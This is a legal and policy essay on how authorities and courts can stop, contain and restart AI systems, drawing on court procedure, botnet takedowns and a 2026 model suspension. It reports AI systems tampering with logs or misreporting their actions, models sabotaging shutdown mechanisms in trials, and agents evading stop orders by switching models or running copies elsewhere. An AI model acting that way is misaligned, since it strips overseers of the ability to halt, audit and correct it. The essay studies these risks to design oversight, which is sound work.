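Rules of evidence mostly deal with faulty machines and dishonest people, but a capable AI system may itself distort the record that a stop depends on, for example by deleting entries or writing a misleading account of what it did. The advisory committee is holding a draft rule on AI-made forgeries in reserve. Under that rule, a party alleging a forgery would have to produce some evidence of it, and the other side would then have to show that the item was more likely than not genuine. That would be difficult if the only other record came from the same system.

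Investigators therefore need records that the system cannot reach. The company that rents out the computers, the network that carries the messages and the organisation that receives them can each record part of what an agent does. If an agent's log shows ten connections to a server and the server's log shows forty, investigators know that the agent's log is incomplete, even if they don't yet know what is missing.

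Outside records usually show what an agent did more clearly than why it did it. They may also belong to several companies, none of which has to share them with a regulator. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence needed to justify a stop. In an emergency, that right would help only if the companies had already been keeping the records and knew whom to send them to.

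## Obtaining a stop order from a court

Companies, private citizens, and officials who cannot order a stop themselves have to take their evidence to a judge. Courts ordered 41 of the 241 stops in Perez's incident study. They can act within a day if the applicant is ready and nobody opposes the order, but they can take months if the defendant is an AI company with good lawyers.

### The fastest route

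The quickest order in an American federal court is a temporary restraining order without notice, which a judge can grant after hearing only from the applicant. The applicant's lawyers file a complaint, a proposed order and sworn statements, and ask for an emergency hearing. The assigned judge usually hears the request, or a judge on call does in the middle of the night.

Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can issue the order without notice to the other side only if sworn statements contain specific facts clearly showing that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can respond. The lawyer requesting the order must also certify in writing any attempt to give notice and explain why the court should not require it. A good reason is that a warning would let the defendant move the system elsewhere.

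The Federal Rules of Civil Procedure's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* requires a stop order to give reasons and describe in reasonable detail what it forbids or requires. An order to "stop the dangerous agents" would probably be too vague, so the applicant would have to name the models, accounts or services to shut down, which takes technical knowledge that an outsider may lack.

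A stop order binds the defendant, its staff and anyone actively working with it, but only once they have actual notice. Serving the order can therefore take longer than getting a judge to sign it, particularly if nobody knows where the defendant is.

A restraining order issued without notice lasts up to 14 days unless the judge extends it. The judge can extend it once for the same period for good reason, or for longer if the defendant consents. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65*, which has the same limit, also requires the judge to record the hour of the order and explain why the injury is irreparable. To keep the system stopped after the order expires, the applicant needs a preliminary injunction, which the judge cannot grant without notifying the defendant. The injunction hearing takes priority over almost everything else on the judge's calendar. The defendant can also ask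 the judge to cancel the restraining order on two days' notice to the applicant, or less if the judge allows it.

Private applicants normally have to provide security, which is money to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. A system that earns $500 million a year, the revenue threshold in the AI Kill Switch Act, takes in about $19 million in 14 days. A judge could require security on that scale, which few victims of a rogue agent could afford. The federal government is exempt from providing security.

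### What the applicant has to show

American judges decide whether to grant an interim order by applying a four-part test from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008). Environmental groups had sued to restrict the Navy's use of sonar off California because it could injure whales and other marine mammals. The Supreme Court lifted the restrictions in dispute and held that an applicant must show that:

- it is likely to win the case;
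- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order;
- the balance of hardship is in its favour;
- the order is in the public interest.

Perez notes that the lower courts had required only a "possibility" of irreparable harm, a standard the Supreme Court called "too lenient". The Supreme Court's stricter test is a poor fit for rare disasters. In the earlier payment-network example, stopping the agent was worthwhile if the chance of an attack was above 2 per cent, but a judge who follows *Winter* would probably refuse to stop it even at 10 per cent, because an attack would still be unlikely.

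Congress could set a lower standard for AI, but it would have to do so explicitly. In *Starbucks v. McKinney* (2024), the Supreme Court applied the four-part test to a request from the federal labour board because Congress had not clearly told judges to use a different one.

"Irreparable" also has a narrower meaning in court than in ordinary speech. Judges usually treat a financial loss as reparable, because the defendant can pay damages later. A firm facing runaway trades might therefore struggle to get an order even while losing millions of dollars a minute. A firm about to lose its source code would have a better case.

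English courts set a lower initial threshold. Under *American Cyanamid v Ethicon* (1975), the applicant only has to show that there is a serious question to be tried. The judge then considers whether money would adequately compensate either side and, if that doesn't settle the matter, which decision carries the lower risk of injustice. This is closer to weighing the harm from each possible mistake, and it gives a regulator with incomplete evidence a better chance of getting an order.

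A High Court duty judge can hear emergency applications by telephone at night and on weekends. An applicant who has not told the other side must disclose the facts that help that side, and normally has to promise to pay for any loss the order wrongly causes. The judge then sets an early date to hear both sides.

An English court order can still be useful after a leak. In *PJS v News Group Newspapers* (2016), the UK Supreme Court kept an injunction in force although the story had already appeared abroad and online. Perez explains that further publication could still add to the distress. By the same reasoning, a court might stop an agent from spreading stolen files after the first copy had leaked.

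### Two botnets

A botnet is a network of computers that criminals have infected and control remotely. Botnets are automated but need no AI, and American courts have shut some down very quickly.

The Waledac botnet could send an estimated 1.5 billion spam emails a day. *Cracking Down on Botnets* (Cranton, 2010) describes Microsoft's action against it as the result of "months of investigation". Microsoft had data on the botnet's spam from early December 2009, more than eleven weeks before the company went to court.

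Microsoft sued 27 unidentified defendants on 22 February 2010. Judge Leonie Brinkema heard the company in private and signed a restraining order the same day, according to the ABA Journal's *Wielding Sealed TRO, Microsoft Shuts Down 270+ Web Addresses*. The order required VeriSign, which manages .com addresses, to disable 277 of them, cutting infected computers off from the servers that sent them instructions. Three days into the operation, Microsoft said it had cut the connections to the vast majority of infected machines.

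VeriSign was the company that could turn the addresses off, though nobody had accused it of wrongdoing. Andre DiMino, whose organisation Shadowserver helped with the takedown, said in Dark Reading's *Microsoft, Researchers Team Up And Tear Down Major Spamming Botnet* that the order gave VeriSign legal protection. A cloud provider that is willing to cut off a dangerous agent might want an order for the same protection if it fears its customer will sue.

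The owners of the addresses had until 8 March, 14 days after the restraining order, to object, but they never came to court. Instead, according to Microsoft's *R.I.P. Waledac* (2010), they tried to knock the systems of Microsoft's lawyers offline and threatened a researcher. The court gave Microsoft final judgment by default on 27 October, 247 days after the order. If Microsoft had needed to wait for that judgment, or even to warn the defendants, they could have moved the botnet to new addresses.

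Coreflood was malware that recorded what people typed, which its operators used to steal from their bank accounts. It emerged in 2002 and by 2008 had infected about 378,000 computers, including machines in hospitals and government agencies, according to Krebs on Security (2011). The US government sued 13 unidentified defendants on 11 April 2011 and obtained a restraining order the next day.

Using separate warrants, officials seized five of the botnet's control servers and 29 internet addresses. The restraining order let the government replace the servers with its own. When an infected computer in the United States requested instructions, the government's server sent a command to stop running Coreflood, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Takes Action to Disable International Botnet*. The government emailed the order to the defendants on 13 April, after the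 takedown had begun.

By 22 April, signals from infected American computers had fallen by nearly 90 per cent, according to the *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011). Signals from abroad fell by more than 75 per cent, although the U.S. government sent no stop commands there, so the commands cannot explain the whole decline. With its servers gone, Coreflood could no longer update itself, and antivirus companies had time to catch up.

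Coreflood tried to start again whenever someone restarted an infected computer, so a 14-day order was too short, and the court continued it as a preliminary injunction. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called the operation "extremely sketchy" because the government was sending commands to private citizens' computers. Owners could opt out.

The court took a day to act against a botnet that had been running for about nine years. By then, investigators knew which servers and addresses to seize, and no defendant was present to oppose the request. After the break-in at Hugging Face, the company could also have sued unidentified defendants, but it did not know whose model to ask a judge to stop.

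### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser with an AI assistant that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop on the customer's instructions. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. It alleged that the assistant did not identify itself as an AI agent and broke Amazon's terms of service, and that Perplexity refused to stop when asked. Amazon relied mainly on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law.

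- **9 March 2026**, about four months after Amazon sued: Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction that barred the assistant from password-protected parts of Amazon's site. As Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts, she thought Amazon would probably win because Amazon itself had not authorised the access, whether or not its customers had.
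- **16 March**, seven days later: Two appeal judges paused the injunction the day before it was due to take effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).
- **1 April**, 16 days later: Perplexity filed its opening brief. It argued that its agent was acting no differently from a person using a browser, Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports.
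- **11 June**, 71 days later: Three appeal judges heard the case.
- **4 August**, 54 days later: They cancelled the injunction.

Judge Smith, writing for the appeal court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), concluded that Perplexity probably had not "accessed" Amazon's computers in the legal sense, so Amazon failed the first part of the *Winter* test. The court sent the case back to the district court, where it remained at the end of August (Ravia and Hammer, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent*). Amazon can continue its lawsuit, but in nine months it had not stopped the assistant, even temporarily.

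The pause protected Perplexity from an injunction that turned out to have a weak legal basis. If the appeal judges had ruled for Amazon, the pause would have left Amazon without protection for 141 days.

A judge would surely move faster if an agent were attacking a hospital than in this commercial dispute, but the same legal difficulty could easily recur. The judges had to apply a 1986 law, written with human hackers in mind, to software that a customer had invited in, and they disagreed about what the law meant. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, recalls describing the first ruling as "a shockingly poor effort". A statute that defined when a court may stop an AI agent would leave less to argue about in an emergency.

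### Acting first and asking a judge afterwards

A legislature can also let officials act immediately, provided they go to a judge soon afterwards. Two existing laws do this for surveillance.

Under Article 5(3) of the EU AI Act, police normally need approval from a judge or independent authority to use live facial recognition, but in a justified emergency they can start without it if they request approval within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, the police must stop immediately and delete all the data and results. The article sets no deadline for the decision, so an unlawful operation could continue while the request is pending.

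The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act deals with that problem better. In an emergency, the Attorney General can authorise surveillance of a suspected foreign agent, but must tell a judge of a special court at the time and apply for an order within seven days. If the judge has not approved the surveillance by then, it must end, and the government generally cannot use what it collected. Congress extended the original 24-hour deadline to 72 hours in 2001 and to seven days in 2008. The time limit on EPA's emergency orders was also extended, from 24 hours to 60 days. These changes suggest that officials find a one-day deadline hard to meet.

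A stop law could have a similar design, although these laws let officials start an activity rather than halt one. Officials could shut down an AI system at once and apply to a judge within a day. The company could restart the system after seven days unless the judge had agreed to keep it stopped. This would let officials collect evidence while the system did no further harm.

The company would lose the protection of an independent decision before the shutdown. That matters more for a shutdown than for surveillance, because police can delete a recording, but a judge cannot give a company back the customers it lost in a week. A judge may also hesitate to restart a system that officials have called dangerous, so the later review could be less independent than it looks. But the company knows at once that the government has shut down its system and can argue its side within days, while people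 under secret surveillance usually never find out.

If the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive affecting Anthropic had needed a judge's approval within seven days and not received it, the directive would have expired automatically, 12 days before full access returned.

For some harms, Congress has removed the need to go to a judge first. Perez explains that under the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, people can ask a platform to remove intimate images of them published without their consent. The platform has 48 hours to comply with a valid request, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. This works because a platform can usually recognise such an image when someone points it out. A cloud provider would find it much harder to judge within 48 hours whether a complaint about a customer's agent was true.

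### When nobody goes to court

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme that used tax records to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year, although many recipients had worked for only part of it. If the average did not match what recipients had reported, the government could demand money back, and they had to prove they did not owe it. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 people.

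The scheme became largely automated in July 2016. Deanna Amato sued over her debt in June 2019, and the Federal Court set it aside on 27 November, almost 41 months after the automation. The court case took less than six of those months. By the time of the ruling, as Perez points out, the government had itself stopped raising debts by this method.

Lack of knowledge explains only part of the earlier delay. Recipients complained publicly within months, and government lawyers had warned in 2014 that the method was probably unlawful. In 2017 a member of a review tribunal ruled several times that averaging could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish those rulings, the government did not appeal, and the scheme continued for everyone else. Few recipients could afford a federal lawsuit over a debt of perhaps a few thousand dollars. When another woman, Madeleine Masterton, sued in early 2019,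 the government recalculated her debt as zero and argued that nothing was left to decide.

The Dutch system SyRI combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government used it mainly in poorer neighbourhoods. The rules that allowed it took effect in September 2014. The District Court of The Hague ruled against SyRI on 5 February 2020, at most 65 months after its first use.

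With SyRI, people's lack of information was a bigger obstacle. The government kept the risk model secret and did not tell people individually that it had flagged them, so they had little reason to sue. A group of civil rights organisations and two well-known writers brought the case in March 2018. The case took about 22 months, much longer than the Robodebt case. The court found that the law violated the right to private life, partly because it was too opaque for anyone to check whether the intrusion was justified. The government did not appeal.

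| | First use to lawsuit | Lawsuit to first order or judgment | Effect on the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac | Unknown | Same day | Cut off most infected computers |
| Coreflood | About 9 years | 1 day | Stopped it on American computers that received the command |
| Amazon v. Perplexity | Under a year | About 4 months | None; the appeal court paused the order |
| Robodebt | About 35 months | Under 6 months | None; the government had already stopped |
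| SyRI | At most 43 months | About 22 months | Ended its use |

Robodebt had already run for 35 months when Amato's case reached the court, so even an instant ruling would not have shortened that period. Earlier lawsuits would have helped much more than faster rulings. Governments could encourage earlier lawsuits by publishing tribunal rulings and telling people when a program has flagged them. They could also let a public body sue on behalf of everyone affected, so that no individual has to risk large legal costs over a small debt. In the SyRI case, a quick interim order might have spared people nearly two years of secret checks, but a judge would have had to accept that the harm was serious enough to stop the system without knowing how it worked.

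## Carrying out the stop and allowing a restart

In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep two AI models from foreign nationals, and less than five hours later the company had switched both off for everyone. No judge took part. Restoring the models took until 1 July because nobody had agreed beforehand what Anthropic would have to fix or who would check it.

### The order against Fable and Mythos

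Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, and gave Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem on Thursday 11 June, during a call about something else, to White House officials, who sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

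The rest happened on Friday 12 June (Eastern time):

- **Morning:** Officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable voluntarily, an official said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).
- **1 pm:** The government telephoned and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company. The caller cited a "national security threat" without explaining it.
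- **5:21 pm:** A written directive arrived, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).
- **9:59 pm:** Fable stopped answering. The programmer Simon Willison had set a script to greet the model about once a minute, and Willison (2026) published the log. Fable replied just before 9:58 and refused a minute later.

The 90 minutes therefore ran out at about 2:30 pm with both models still running. Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models* describes this period as the time Anthropic had before licensing restrictions would follow. The written directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic needed 4 hours and 38 minutes to carry it out.

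The two sides disagree about how much warning the government gave. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign it saw Fable as a threat before the ultimatum. A White House official called the directive "a last resort after begging them for hours", according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act Against Anthropic's AI*.

Talks in Washington had stalled by 16 June. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic promised in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms would follow "as quickly as possible".

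### What the order shows

The Fable case shows that a government can stop a leading AI model within two days of hearing about a problem, but the circumstances made this easy. The company was American, could cut off access itself, and obeyed a letter that threatened criminal and civil penalties. Officials also had a head start because the National Security Agency had reportedly been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. No attack was known to be in progress. The agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal copied data in about an hour. If the company had needed four and a half hours to obey a stop order, even an order that arrived as the agent started would have come too late.

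The directive gave no details of the security concern, and Anthropic said the same day that it had received only verbal evidence. Anthropic had to infer the problem from a report that it believed had prompted the order. A company can't block only the fault if it doesn't know what the fault is, so leaving out the reasons makes a total shutdown more likely.

Anthropic later tested other models using the techniques in Amazon's report. Several weaker models found the same software vulnerabilities, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. An administration official argued that other models were not comparable threats because they fell short of Mythos. The government seems to have been worried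 about the model's overall capability, while Anthropic was responding to concerns about one particular bypass. A short written finding would have made clear which concern Anthropic had to address.

The directive also cut off people it did not cover. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology counts as exporting it, even inside the United States. Anthropic had to keep the models from its own foreign employees. It could not immediately and reliably check its users' nationality, so Americans lost access too. Before issuing an order like this, officials could ask the company which groups of users it can separate.

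The procedure was weakest before the release and after the stop. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government several times that Fable was coming, and that officials did not object. An objection at that point would not have disrupted anyone's work. After the stop, the models needed government approval to return to foreign users, but the government did not publish criteria for granting it. Officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. Lawyers also doubted that export-control law allowed the order, a question the courts would have to decide.

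### Where a stop can act

The harness that connects an agent's model to its tools is ordinary software, so, as Perez points out, people can stop it by ordinary means even if the model resists. An order can be carried out in several places, which different companies often control.

| Where the stop acts | Who controls it | What stops | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model service | The developer, or a cloud company offering the model | New answers from that model | Agents that switch to another model; actions already under way |
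| User account | The company providing the service | One customer's access | Everyone else's access; the same customer under another name |
| Credentials and tools | Whoever issued the password or runs the tool, such as a bank | The agent's use of that account or tool | The agent itself, with its other tools |
| Cloud computing | The cloud provider | Programs on the rented machines | Copies with another provider; a model hosted elsewhere |
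| Hardware | The owner of the machines or data centre | Everything on those machines | Anything on other machines |

The June directive applied to the model service. When Willison's script tried to use Fable, it received an error message with instructions to use another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8. An agent programmed to switch models after such an error could have continued its task almost at once. That would be welcome if the worry was Fable's special abilities, but if the task itself was the danger, the directive would not have stopped it. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised businesses to look for internal tools and agents that still sent requests to the withdrawn models and to check how they handled failed requests.

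Closing one account is much more precise. A few weeks before the directive, the government asked Anthropic to end a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and a source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that it complied quickly. This works when officials know which customer is dangerous, but it would have done little about a bypass that any user could try.

Revoking stolen credentials is often the quickest way for a victim to cut off an agent, because a company can revoke its own credentials without knowing whose agent stole them, as Hugging Face did. But an agent that has used one credential to create others keeps its access until someone finds and revokes those too.

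A cloud provider can switch off the machines that run an agent's program, but it may not know which of its customers' programs is dangerous. Hardware controls are even less precise, because one data centre serves many customers. Engineers have proposed chips with built-in off-switches, but cutting the power is still the more obvious option.

An order addressed to only one of these companies may leave the agent running. If the agent is actively attacking others, officials would do better to order the model's developer, the agent's operator and the cloud provider to act at the same time, so that it has less chance to move. The operator's customers usually cannot shut it down themselves. In TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, the lawyer Nikki Bhargava says that some companies now ask AI vendors for a contractual right to intervene, because they cannot turn off a system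 that runs on somebody else's machines.

Telling the agent to stop is the least reliable method. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials of 13 models, in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97 per cent of runs to finish their task. Most models became more likely to resist when researchers put the instruction to allow shutdown in the model's standing instructions. The trials tested 2025 models in artificial situations. In a separate set of more realistic scenarios, models resisted in about 16 per cent of cases.

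Agents can also obey too easily. One shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrator rights because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. The controls that carry out a stop order therefore need to be out of the agent's reach and to check who is giving the command.

### Copies that an order cannot reach

A developer can withdraw a model from its own service because every request passes through machines that it controls or rents. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, other people can run their own copies without contacting it. An order to the developer can stop further downloads from its site, but it can't switch off copies on other people's computers.

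Officials would have to find each person running a copy, or go to the companies on which many of them depend. In *Google Spain*, a European court did something similar with personal information when it required the search engine to remove links to an old newspaper notice from searches for a man's name, although the notice itself stayed online. Officials could order websites that distribute models to remove a model and cloud providers to stop hosting it. The largest models need expensive machines, so this might stop a good share of the copies in regular use. People with their own machines, or with a host in a country that ignores the order, could continue running it.

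Courts also disagree about whether their orders can apply in other countries. Canada's Supreme Court upheld an order to remove search results worldwide, while the EU's highest court declined to require worldwide removal in a privacy case. An order to stop an autonomous system might therefore not apply abroad.

Even if no copies have left the company, it is hard to prove that a model has been deleted. Everalbum, an American photo-storage company, collected its users' photographs without proper consent and trained a face-recognition model on them. Because deleting only the photographs would have left Everalbum with the model, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) gave the company 90 days in May 2021 to delete any models or algorithms it had developed with the users' biometric data, as well as face data it had created without their consent.

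Everalbum had to confirm each deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury. Perez explains that outsiders would struggle to check such a statement, because someone can copy a model's weights quickly and further training can make a descendant of the model hard to recognise. A regulator could search the company's servers and still miss a copy stored on a separate disk. A 2024 order required the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to delete its facial-recognition models and, as a second safeguard, to stop using any such system in its stores for five years. Inspectors can check a ban on visible cameras and software more easily than they can prove that no copy of a file exists.

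Deleting a model is a poor choice in an emergency because it destroys evidence of what went wrong, and a court that later finds the order unlawful can't restore the model. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to preserve the weights when they carry out a stop. An independent party could hold the only usable copy, and officials could decide whether to delete it after they finish investigating.

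### When stopping does harm

In a chemical plant, the running process may keep heat and pressure under control, so an abrupt halt can be dangerous. Plants therefore have written shutdown sequences and trained operators, with automatic equipment as a backup. Under American workplace-safety law, a judge's order to stop a dangerous operation must allow it to be shut down "in a safe and orderly manner", and the people needed to carry out the shutdown may stay.

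A halted system can also become dangerous later. On the evening of 5 July 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, just over seven miles above the town of Lac-Mégantic. He set too few hand brakes to hold the train without the air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. A fire then broke out in the lead locomotive, and firefighters shut off its fuel and, following the railway's instructions, its electrical breakers. With the locomotive off, the air brakes lost pressure, and shortly before one in the morning the train began to roll. It derailed in the centre of town, and the fire and explosions killed 47 people.

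Shutting the engine down was a sensible response to the fire, but nobody had made sure that something else would hold the train. Canadian and American regulators responded with rules for securing unattended trains.

Stopping a software agent can also leave a task in an unsafe state. Suppose an agent is paying 500 invoices and a shutdown order stops it during payment 301. The bank may have sent the money before the agent recorded the payment. In that case, a replacement that starts from the agent's records would pay the supplier twice. To prevent this, the company could give every payment a unique number, so that the bank rejects a repeat, and keep a record of each step outside the agent. Perez notes that many deployed agents lack basic protections such as a way to reverse their actions.

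For an agent with unfinished tasks, a safe state would require at least the following:

- The agent can start no new task and has no working credentials.
- Somebody has cancelled its scheduled jobs and the messages it has queued for later.
- Each half-finished transaction has been completed, reversed or passed to a named person.
- Any service that people depend on has a substitute, even a slow manual one.
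- Logs, and the model's weights where they matter, are stored where the agent cannot alter them.

If the agent may be hostile, a person or a simple separate program should do this tidying up, because leaving it to the agent would give it more time and access. Standards for machinery distinguish between cutting the power at once and bringing the machine to a controlled stop first. Whoever orders an AI agent to be stopped could choose between the same two methods. If the agent is stealing data, the operator should cut its access immediately, even if that breaks some transactions. A scheduling program that has begun to discriminate can finish the day's appointments while staff prepare to take over.

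Putting a system into a safe state also does not repair the damage it has already done. In one of Perez's scenarios, an agent diverts electricity from the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Halting the agent does not bring the plants back immediately, because they take days to regain capacity. The shutdown order would also have to provide for an emergency water supply.

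### How long the company gets

Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, a hosting company has one hour after receiving an official removal order to take the material down or block it in the EU. Companies must have a contact point for receiving these orders electronically. Except in emergencies, an authority must explain the procedure to a company at least 12 hours before sending its first order. The one-hour deadline is realistic because officials have already identified the material and the company knows an order may come.

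Within the 48 hours allowed by the US TAKE IT DOWN Act, a platform must check each request itself and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies, so it needs longer than a company that receives an official order for one item.

| Rule or order | Time allowed | What the company has to do |
|---|---|---|
| EU terrorist-content regulation | 1 hour | Remove or block material that officials have identified |
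| TAKE IT DOWN Act | 48 hours | Check the request, remove the image and look for identical copies |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | No fixed number of hours; confirmation "as soon as practicable" | Slow, restrict or shut down an AI system |
| Directive on Fable and Mythos | Immediate; Anthropic took 4 hours 38 minutes | Keep foreign nationals from two models |
| Rite Aid order | 45 days | Delete images and the models made from them |
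| Everalbum order | 90 days | Delete face data and the models made from it |

Under the Kill Switch bill's wording, a company would not have to do the impossible, but it and the government could spend the first hours arguing about what is practicable. A one-hour deadline for everything would be too rigid, because a company that had practised could probably cut off new requests in that time but could not safely close thousands of unfinished tasks.

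A law could set a separate deadline for each step of a shutdown. It might allow an hour to block new activity, a day to reach a safe state and report what was still running, and several weeks for any deletion. The company could ask for more time on the later steps while the dangerous activity remained blocked. It would be unlikely to meet even the first deadline unless it had already built and tested a way to shut the system down. Some limits can stop a system before any order arrives, but a company still needs to be able to carry out orders in situations those limits don't cover.

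### Repair, proof and return

Aviation has the most developed procedure for returning a halted system to service. A Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. China grounded the model on 11 March, Europe's regulator on 12 March, and the FAA on 13 March. The FAA's order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing", which was the safe state for an aircraft in flight.

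The fault involved flight-control software, a sensor that fed it, the pilots' response and the FAA's certification of the design. Boeing had to change the software, pilots needed new training, and regulators had to review the result. The FAA lifted the prohibition on 18 November 2020, after 616 days, with a directive listing the corrections each aircraft needed before flying again.

The grounding order set no date for the fleet's return, and it didn't require investigators to finish their work first. The same was true when the FAA grounded Boeing's 787 in January 2013 after two battery incidents. Airlines could fly the 787 again once they had modified the battery system by an approved method. The regulator wanted evidence that the danger was gone, which it could sometimes get before anyone had fully explained the cause.

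| | Boeing 737 MAX | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 13 March 2019 | 12 June 2026 |
| Repair | New software and pilot training | A new classifier to block the reported bypass |
| Validation | Review and recertification by regulators | Tests by Anthropic and the Commerce Department's AI centre |
| Condition for return | A published list of corrections for every aircraft | Government approval, with no published test |
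| Return | From 18 November 2020, as airlines completed the work | 1 July 2026 |
| Time from halt to return | 616 days | 19 days |

Much of the difference in time arose because Anthropic could put one new classifier in front of every user at once, while airlines had to work on each aircraft and retrain crews. According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases, and government researchers who tested both the old and new safeguards found them extremely strong. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming, so it still disrupts some of users' work.

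Fable returned in sensible stages. Mythos, which had fewer safeguards, came back first, but only for selected organisations. Staging limits the damage if a repair fails and gives officials evidence from real use before they restore access for everyone. It works best if they decide beforehand what would make them halt the system again.

Sometimes a system can be repaired without being stopped. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars over Autosteer, a driver-assistance feature, by sending them a software update with more warnings and restrictions. Every car stayed on the road, which spared drivers disruption, but any car without the update was still running the faulty version. This method would therefore be a bad way to handle a fault likely to kill someone within days.

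A restart rule for AI would need to state what the company must prove, who tests the repair and how soon officials must answer. Without a deadline, a temporary stop could become permanent because nobody made a decision. On 27 June, 15 days after Fable went offline, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported only that insiders hoped it would return in the coming week.

Anthropic has since proposed a common scale for rating bypasses of a model's safeguards and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale would measure how much capability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily people can find the technique. It could help officials decide when to stop a model and when to let it return. But Anthropic's tests suggest that the Fable bypass would score low on the first measure, and the companies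 drafting the scale have an interest in where the thresholds are set. A regulator would therefore need its own testers to use the scale.

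## Challenging a stop order

A company that disagrees with a stop order can ask a court to cancel it through judicial review. The court can take years to decide fully, so whether the order stays in force in the meantime often matters more to both sides than the final ruling.

### What the court examines

American judges can check an agency's legal power and procedure, and they can also cancel an order for being "arbitrary and capricious". In *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California explains that officials fail this test if they relied on factors Congress did not want them to consider, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that conflicts with their own evidence.

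How much a company gains by winning depends on which fault it proves:

| What the judge examines | The company's argument | Can officials issue the order again? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | No law allowed this order | Only under a different law |
| Procedure | Officials skipped a notice, consultation or finding | Usually, once they take the missing step |
| Reasons | The evidence does not support the order | Yes, if they have better evidence |
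| Proportionality | A milder measure would have worked | Yes, in a narrower form |
| Purpose | Officials really wanted something else, such as to punish a critic | Only with a genuine reason that a judge will believe |

European courts routinely consider whether a milder measure would have been enough, while American courts do so mainly where a statute requires officials to look for one.

When someone challenges an agency's reasoning in court, judges rely mostly on what officials knew and wrote down when they decided. Officials who stop a system first and work out their reasons later may therefore lose even if the danger was real. A page of findings written on the day of the order could help their case more than a long expert report written a month later.

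Judges are most cautious about overruling officials on technical questions and national security, where they have less expertise than the officials and a mistake could do great harm. This deference matters most when the evidence is incomplete, as it usually is when officials act early. A judge who demands strong evidence might cancel most early stop orders, while a very deferential one would give companies little protection against a bad order.

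### While the case is pending

A court can suspend a stop order until it has decided the case. Suppose officials halt a system for six months and the lawsuit takes seven. If the judge refuses to suspend the order, the system stays off for the full six months, even if the government later loses. If the judge suspends it, the system keeps running during the lawsuit, and any harm the officials feared may happen before the ruling.

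When someone asks a federal appeals court to suspend an agency's order, the court weighs much the same four factors as a judge deciding whether to grant a preliminary injunction. The court may have only a few weeks to study the evidence.

### The drilling moratorium

On 28 May 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon explosion, the Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck Offshore, which owned ships that served the drilling industry, sued. Judge Martin Feldman blocked the ban on 22 June because the department had not justified treating every deepwater rig as equally dangerous.

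The department issued a second ban on 12 July, 20 days later. It was based on more detailed findings, according to 600 Camp's *Contempt finding reversed against Interior Dep’t about drilling moratorium* (2012), but Courthouse News reported that drilling companies thought it almost identical to the first. In February 2011 Feldman held the department in contempt for defying his injunction. He awarded Hornbeck about $530,000 in legal fees, according to the law firm Liskow.

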